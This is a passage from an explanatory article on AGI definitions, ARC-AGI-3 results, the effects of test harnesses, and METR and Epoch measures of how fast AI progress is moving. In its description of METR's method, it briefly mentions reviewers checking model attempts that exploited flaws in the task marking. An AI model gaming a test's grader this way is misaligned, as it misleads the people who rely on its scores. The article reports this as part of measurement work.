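| A profile based on human mental tests | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that the systems replace workers |
| The view that "AGI" is not a useful term | Refuses to answer yes or no |

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the table mainly shows how much the verdict depends on the definition. The claim depends heavily on its reference to "many" tasks, because a system can beat an educated adult on many tests and still be unable to remember what happened the day before.

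Whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect its share price, contracts and the rules that apply to it. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement by OpenAI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on it. A panel can prevent one party from deciding alone, but it still needs a definition to apply.

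### Is human intelligence general?

Some researchers think the search for a definition is misguided because no intelligence is truly general. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation methods in 1997. Under the theorem, any two such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

For example, a learner might see the first two lights in a row of three and have to guess whether the third is on. There are eight possible patterns. The rule "the third light matches the second" is right in four of them, and the opposite rule is right in the other four. If all eight patterns are equally likely, no rule can be right more than half the time. A rule can do better only if some patterns are more common, perhaps because neighbouring lights tend to match, and the learner's assumptions fit those patterns.

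Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. An athlete can run, swim and climb, but a human body can't survive on most planets in the universe. He thinks human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three, and almost helpless in four. They are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule. He concludes that generality is always relative to a range of tasks, and therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale.

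Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who led AI research at Meta for many years, made a blunter version of the argument in December 2025. He said the idea of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that we seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to solve. He mentioned chess, at which computers are far better than people.

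Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and that today's large AI models resemble it in this respect. He also found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

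LeCun answered that their disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he defended his claim with a calculation. Two on-off signals have four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules for answering yes or no to them. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each is on or off, the number of possible rules is 2^(2^1,000,000). By his generous estimate, all the connections in a brain could store about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, enough to distinguish at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) rules. The brain can therefore carry out only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules.

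The calculation is sound, but nearly all of those rules are patternless, and nobody would want to use them. The no-free-lunch theorem is limited as an argument about AGI for the same reason, because it gives problems that never arise the same weight as those that do. Legg and Hutter avoid this by giving more weight to simple environments, and the other definitions avoid it by covering only tasks that people do. A machine could match people at all of those tasks and still be very bad at most conceivable problems.

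LeCun's point about efficiency is harder to dismiss. He agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could eventually compute anything, but noted that this would be hopelessly slow for most problems. Hassabis's argument is about what a brain or a model could learn with unlimited time and memory, which no test can check. Chollet's efficiency measure and DeepMind's profiles cover only what a system learns and does with the resources it has.

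## How general are the AI systems of late 2026?

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a sensible first test of the newest systems, because he designed them so that memory and practice would help as little as possible. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares by 30, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill the inside of every blue outline with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private.

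Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answered immediately did badly on the tests for about five years, however much text they had trained on. Reasoning models made the breakthrough in late 2024. Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People took about five minutes on average to solve one, up from 30 seconds.

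High scores on these two versions are no longer good evidence of generality. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither them nor ARC, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that software confirms. After millions of these, few test puzzles differ much from what the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened to both versions, deliberately or not.

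Systems built for the puzzles can do well too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's latest competition scored 91.25% on version 2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A model with only 76 million weights, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's count, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. A network that small is very unlikely to be able to draft a contract or explain a poem.

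### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the earlier puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trying things. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

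The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level, so a system that tries every button does badly even if it eventually wins. Thinking doesn't count as an action. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish, so this is a higher standard than it sounds. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

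The best model scored about 0.5% at the March release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing a long session. Scores have kept rising since then, as ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's report show:

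| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models are far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently carries over poorly to the games, which fits the foundation's suspicion that models had practised the puzzles.

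### The model and the software around it

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores comes from a difference in what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI had described the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its staff. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

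Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness at full effort. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

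ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But the standard score partly measures how well a model copes with losing its train of thought after each move, which no human tester had to do. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning also gives it no extra information about the game. The 99.9% therefore seems a fair measure of what Astra can work out when it can remember its own thoughts.

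Other harnesses add more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schema*, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose to 95.35%. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher setting and kept the better result, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the figure. The people who chose the method also deserve some of the credit. Astra needed less help of this kind. When ARC Prize gave it a workspace for running code, it wrote its own maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols.

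Even a perfect score measures only a limited kind of learning. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Twenty-five of the games are public, so a developer could in principle generate thousands of similar ones for practice, as developers seem to have done with the puzzles. The foundation plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

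### Research math and poor judgement

The best systems of 2026 have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it. Their greatest strength is math. The Russian news article *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (Nakanune.ru, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon proved that any solid without dents or holes can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself, the three-dimensional case of a conjecture Hugo Hadwiger made in 1957. Another system based on the same model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

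Other claims are less certain. On 4 December, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the last open case of the generalised Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed infinitely many four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but can't be smoothly matched to one, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*. One construction appears to have a Lean version, but independent mathematicians had only begun to study the papers.

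In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams called the claim unverified. Nakanune.ru and 72news.ru have since listed the hypothesis among the problems AI has solved, but neither cites a check by other mathematicians.

Systems that do this kind of work can fail at tasks that look much easier. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, but later scored 7.8% on simple two-dimensional games. Much of that failure came from the test harness, but even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

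Newer models are similarly uneven at practical work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days. They built a working operating system that starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and network access. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the same model scored 51.4%, and the best score by any model was 53.9%.

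Anthropic gave teams of specialists access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions, and asked them to plan difficult biology projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results from Anthropic's safety report. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and treating small variations on existing work as new.

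Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that AI capabilities are "spiky", and that models are already superintelligent at math in many ways but still weak at some kinds of common sense. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models do well where their training covered the subject thoroughly and software can check each answer exactly. Math and programming meet both conditions. Software cannot check whether an experiment is a good idea, so developers have much less to train on.

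The foundation dislikes the word "jagged" because it thinks the unevenness follows from what developers trained the model to do. It says human reasoning, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. That contrast seems too strong, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about law.

### Success once and success every time

A system that can do a task may not do it reliably. In one test of financial and business analysis, a model must pick the right figures out of real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate how much California's Medicaid program spends on medical transport. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If it were equally reliable on every question, that score would mean it was right about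 91% of the time on any one attempt.

A model that answers each question correctly on 80% of attempts would get five attempts in a row right on only 33% of the questions (0.8⁵). At 50% per attempt, it would do so on 3%. The same arithmetic applies to a job with five steps if a mistake at any step spoils the result. Researchers who measure the longest task a model can complete therefore often give one length for a 50% success rate and a shorter one for 80%.

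An AI system's errors matter less when its work is easy to check. A mathematician with a proof checker can ask for a hundred attempts, discard 99 and still have a theorem. A payroll clerk who has to check every payslip by hand may save little time with a system that gets 90% of them right. This is probably part of why AI has achieved striking results in math but still can't do ordinary office work without supervision.

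### Physical work

General-purpose models have begun to control robots, using skills they learned mostly from text and pictures. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for the previous Fable. It also outscored most AI systems built specifically to control robots. In Anthropic's demonstrations, the model used robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. Anthropic says the model's skill extends to tasks it was not explicitly trained on.

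The gain in a single model generation was large, but a simulator leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, including worn parts, slippery surfaces and people walking past. The best evidence from a real workplace is for a specialised system, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That result covers one family of tasks. No system in these reports could arrive at an unfamiliar building site and learn the work an apprentice does in her first month.

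### Learning that lasts

Astra retains what it learns while playing a game only for that session, because its weights don't change. The standard harness lets it carry notes from one level to the next, and OpenAI's harness also keeps its reasoning, but both do so only within a single game. ARC-AGI-3 measures how fast a system learns an unfamiliar game, so a model could get a perfect score without getting any better from one game to the next.

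Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, an earlier feature on AGI, listed this among the main weaknesses of language models. Better records now hide some of the effects. The winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. A searchable record helps a model much as a diary helps someone with amnesia. It helps with facts and past decisions, but much less with skills that come from long practice.

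How quickly models learn in the first place is harder to judge. An essay on an effective altruism forum, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that AI learns far more slowly than people. Its example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II from many human matches and then from 60,000 years of play against itself. Astra, by contrast, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But ARC Prize counts only the moves made inside the game, not what the model learned in training or what the human testers had learned since birth.

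### Has AGI arrived?

Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with the release of Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as writing that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize does not accept that this makes Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it describes Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

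Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig say AGI arrived no later than 2023. Agüera y Arcas thinks people who disagree often confuse AGI with superintelligence, consciousness or having a soul. He considers the first language models general even though they were barely articulate, so for him Astra's scores don't affect whether AGI has arrived. Goertzel, Bach and Marcus agree with him on most of the facts about the early chatbots, but would require much more of a system before calling it AGI.

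Ben Goertzel tells Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. The first complaint depends partly on how he defines AGI, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be AGI under most definitions. The second is a claim about Astra's abilities, and the math results since September are some evidence against it. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, tells Nakanune.ru that AI has so far solved only problems that people had posed. Researchers could test whether a model can find a question worth asking, and ARC Prize intends to try.

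Joscha Bach objects that the models need far too much data. Nobody disputes that they need a lot of data, but people disagree about whether general intelligence means learning efficiently, as it does for Chollet, or whether the finished system's abilities are enough.

Gary Marcus published a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay and has disputed that Astra is AGI. He also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models would presumably get a higher total, but they will struggle with that part of the test as long as their weights stay fixed between conversations. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, took a position between the two sides, calling the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

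OpenAI's charter defines general AI in terms of economically valuable work, and an October 2026 article in EconoTimes points out that scores on games leave open whether Astra meets that standard. At the time, OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. In November, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a new version of GDPval, with projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. That gain doesn't show how either model compares with professionals.

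## Is progress in general capability speeding up?

A measure of AI can rise quickly while its growth rate stays constant. Suppose AI models can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After a year, models can do tasks of about 3.3 hours, and after two years about 10.8 hours. The second year adds more hours than the first, but the growth is exponential at a constant rate because the length multiplies by about 3.3 each year.

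Progress accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter. If it falls from seven months to four and stays there, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new rate. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the doubling time keeps falling. The last row of this table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

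| Doubling time | Length after one year | Length after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Four months | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Four months at first, then ever shorter | About 10 hours | Over 400 hours |

If the pattern in the last row continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so something would have to interrupt it. After the first year, though, the last two rows differ by only about two hours. Measurements of AI are rough, so a year of data isn't enough to reliably distinguish growth that feeds itself from growth that is fast but steady.

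### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it explained that agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many steps together, so it decided to track the length of the tasks they could finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

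1. It collects self-contained tasks that software can mark, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for attempts that exploited a flaw in the marking.
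4. METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

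A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

In January, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with the larger set of tasks. The table includes five of these models, with METR's 95% ranges, and one later result.

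| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for METR to measure reliably |

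In March, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had raised its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The increase from minutes to many hours is far larger than any of these errors.

### How fast the horizon is doubling

METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 196 days, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The estimate gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as it would if progress were accelerating, but each later start also leaves fewer models to fit a line through.

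The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured growth between them was faster even though the models hadn't changed.

METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR timed people on only five of those. When a model can do almost every task, the data barely constrain the curve, so the true horizon could be 20 hours or 100. The chart therefore became imprecise in the year when people disagreed most about the pace of progress.

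*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human time as exact, though some of the times rest on very few attempts. If those times were all wrong by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But every model's horizon would shift together, so the growth rate would hardly change. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend more. For example, if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

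METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published this update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

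### A single score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, much like an IQ score. No model has taken every test, so Epoch uses the tests that models have in common to estimate how hard each test is and which ability score best fits each model's results. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

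The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. But the early part of the index is weak evidence. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an error range of 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year's progress at the faster rate, and Epoch advises caution about any score from before 2023.

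The public frontier has since advanced at roughly the same rate. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and use different methods, so the gap between them is not evidence of further acceleration.

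Epoch's index and METR's chart agree fairly well. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential curve on METR's chart. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

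### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more carefully. Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to four measures of progress. It then fitted each curve to the early data alone and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the index, METR's horizons and a score built from math tests.

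The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other rising curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate or rule out a rate that is still increasing.

Progress on the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, did not speed up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of math and programming, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work without checkable answers.

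*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also links the faster pace to reasoning. When models had to answer without writing out any steps, the best of them, such as GPT-5.5, had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. Much of the gain on longer tasks evidently comes from letting models work through a problem, which they could not do in the same way before late 2024.

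### Whether a second acceleration began in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview raised the question again. In the spring, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared it with earlier trends in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outside estimates put Mythos about on trend on Epoch's index. On Anthropic's similar index, which probably includes more programming and agent work, it looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the apparent speed-up were chance and an unusually large training run.

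Todd expected Mythos to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours and called the result a key thing to watch. Naam gives the measured figure as four hours, which is below Todd's estimate but above the one hour Todd had given for Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier.

Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone show little acceleration beyond the step at Mythos. The stronger claim depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index favours easily checked tasks and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't settle the matter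 because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the argument about this finding concerns AI's role in its own development.

### Why the shape of a curve can mislead

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, looks like the clearest case of explosive progress. The best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

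A steady rise in ability can produce the same jump. In the statistical model behind Epoch's math score, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. One unit of extra ability raises it to 73%, and another to 88%. If a model starts three units below a test's difficulty and gains one unit every two months, its scores will be:

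5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%

That sequence takes 14 months and ends almost exactly where FrontierMath did. The score seems to accelerate and then stall, although ability rose by the same amount each time.

*General capability*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, applies this objection to every measure of AI. A higher score usually means a better model, but the step from 130 to 140 on Epoch's index may not represent the same gain in capability as the step from 140 to 150. The equal spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. According to the essay, the benchmarks also depend on the models, since researchers write new tests with current systems in mind. A change of pace in the index could therefore partly reflect a change in the tests.

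Time horizons avoid some of this because hours are a real unit, but each doubling of hours need not be an equal step in difficulty. Some researchers expect horizons to grow ever faster because they think a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's post replied that getting good at projects lasting weeks doesn't make junior programmers able to direct one lasting years. If so, longer tasks require abilities that shorter ones don't test, and the trend could slow down.

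The tests also contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software repairs, and reported in February that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so neither the level nor the trend of scores on such a benchmark is reliable.

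### Tests and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite right answer, while real work often involves other people and goals that nobody has fully stated. The human completion times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee might need far less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely engineers, investors and journalists share the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers, a conclusion that METR rejects.

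Records from inside AI companies give a better idea of performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Progress on real work was fast, though the agents still failed more often than not. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI's staff may have changed which jobs they handed over as the agents improved, which could bias the trend either way.

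Naam reaches a much gloomier conclusion from the task lengths that agents complete 80% of the time, which he calculates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's use of people new to a project could explain a gap of up to about ten times, which leaves much of the difference unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. His calculation adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools, and five months is a short period, but the gap is too large for the adjustment to explain.

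AI's effects get weaker as one moves from test scores to finished products and profits. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is only one step in making a product, and people still have to decide what to build, test the result and find customers. In Census surveys that asked the same question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. In a McKinsey survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

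Slow adoption is weak evidence about the pace of AI research, since firms can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. But it does count against assuming that useful output doubles whenever the time horizon doubles.

### Computing power and money

If developers multiply their computing power by the same factor every year, progress should continue at a similar rate. For progress to speed up, computing power would have to grow faster too, or developers would have to use it better.

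Both may have happened in 2024. Epoch notes that within a few months, developers trained reasoning models, used far more reinforcement learning and devoted more computing power to each answer. Some of these changes can't be repeated. For example, if a developer raises reinforcement learning from 2% to 50% of its training computation, that is a 25-fold increase with no new chips, but the share can then at most double. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training computation.

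A single large training run has a similar effect. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, so Todd infers that the model may be about five times larger. Such a jump brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and the company can't repeat it every few months.

Experts disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from higher spending. According to Infobae, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so the whole field may not have sped up by as much.

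Revenue pays for more computing power, and AI companies' revenue has been growing faster each year. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even when neither company's growth does. If one company triples its revenue each year from 10 to 30 to 90, and another grows tenfold each year from 1 to 10 to 100, their total grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.8-fold in the second. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

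The supply of chips may set the limit. The cost of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% over four months leading up to Todd's spring analysis, a sign that demand was outrunning supply. He doubted that Anthropic could sustain its first-quarter growth, equivalent to 81-fold a year, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve that many customers.

METR found no evidence of a serious obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the conclusion. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and some better methods may work only in models larger than any yet trained. If so, a slowdown in building data centres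 would also slow the discovery of new methods.

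## Is AI speeding up its own development?

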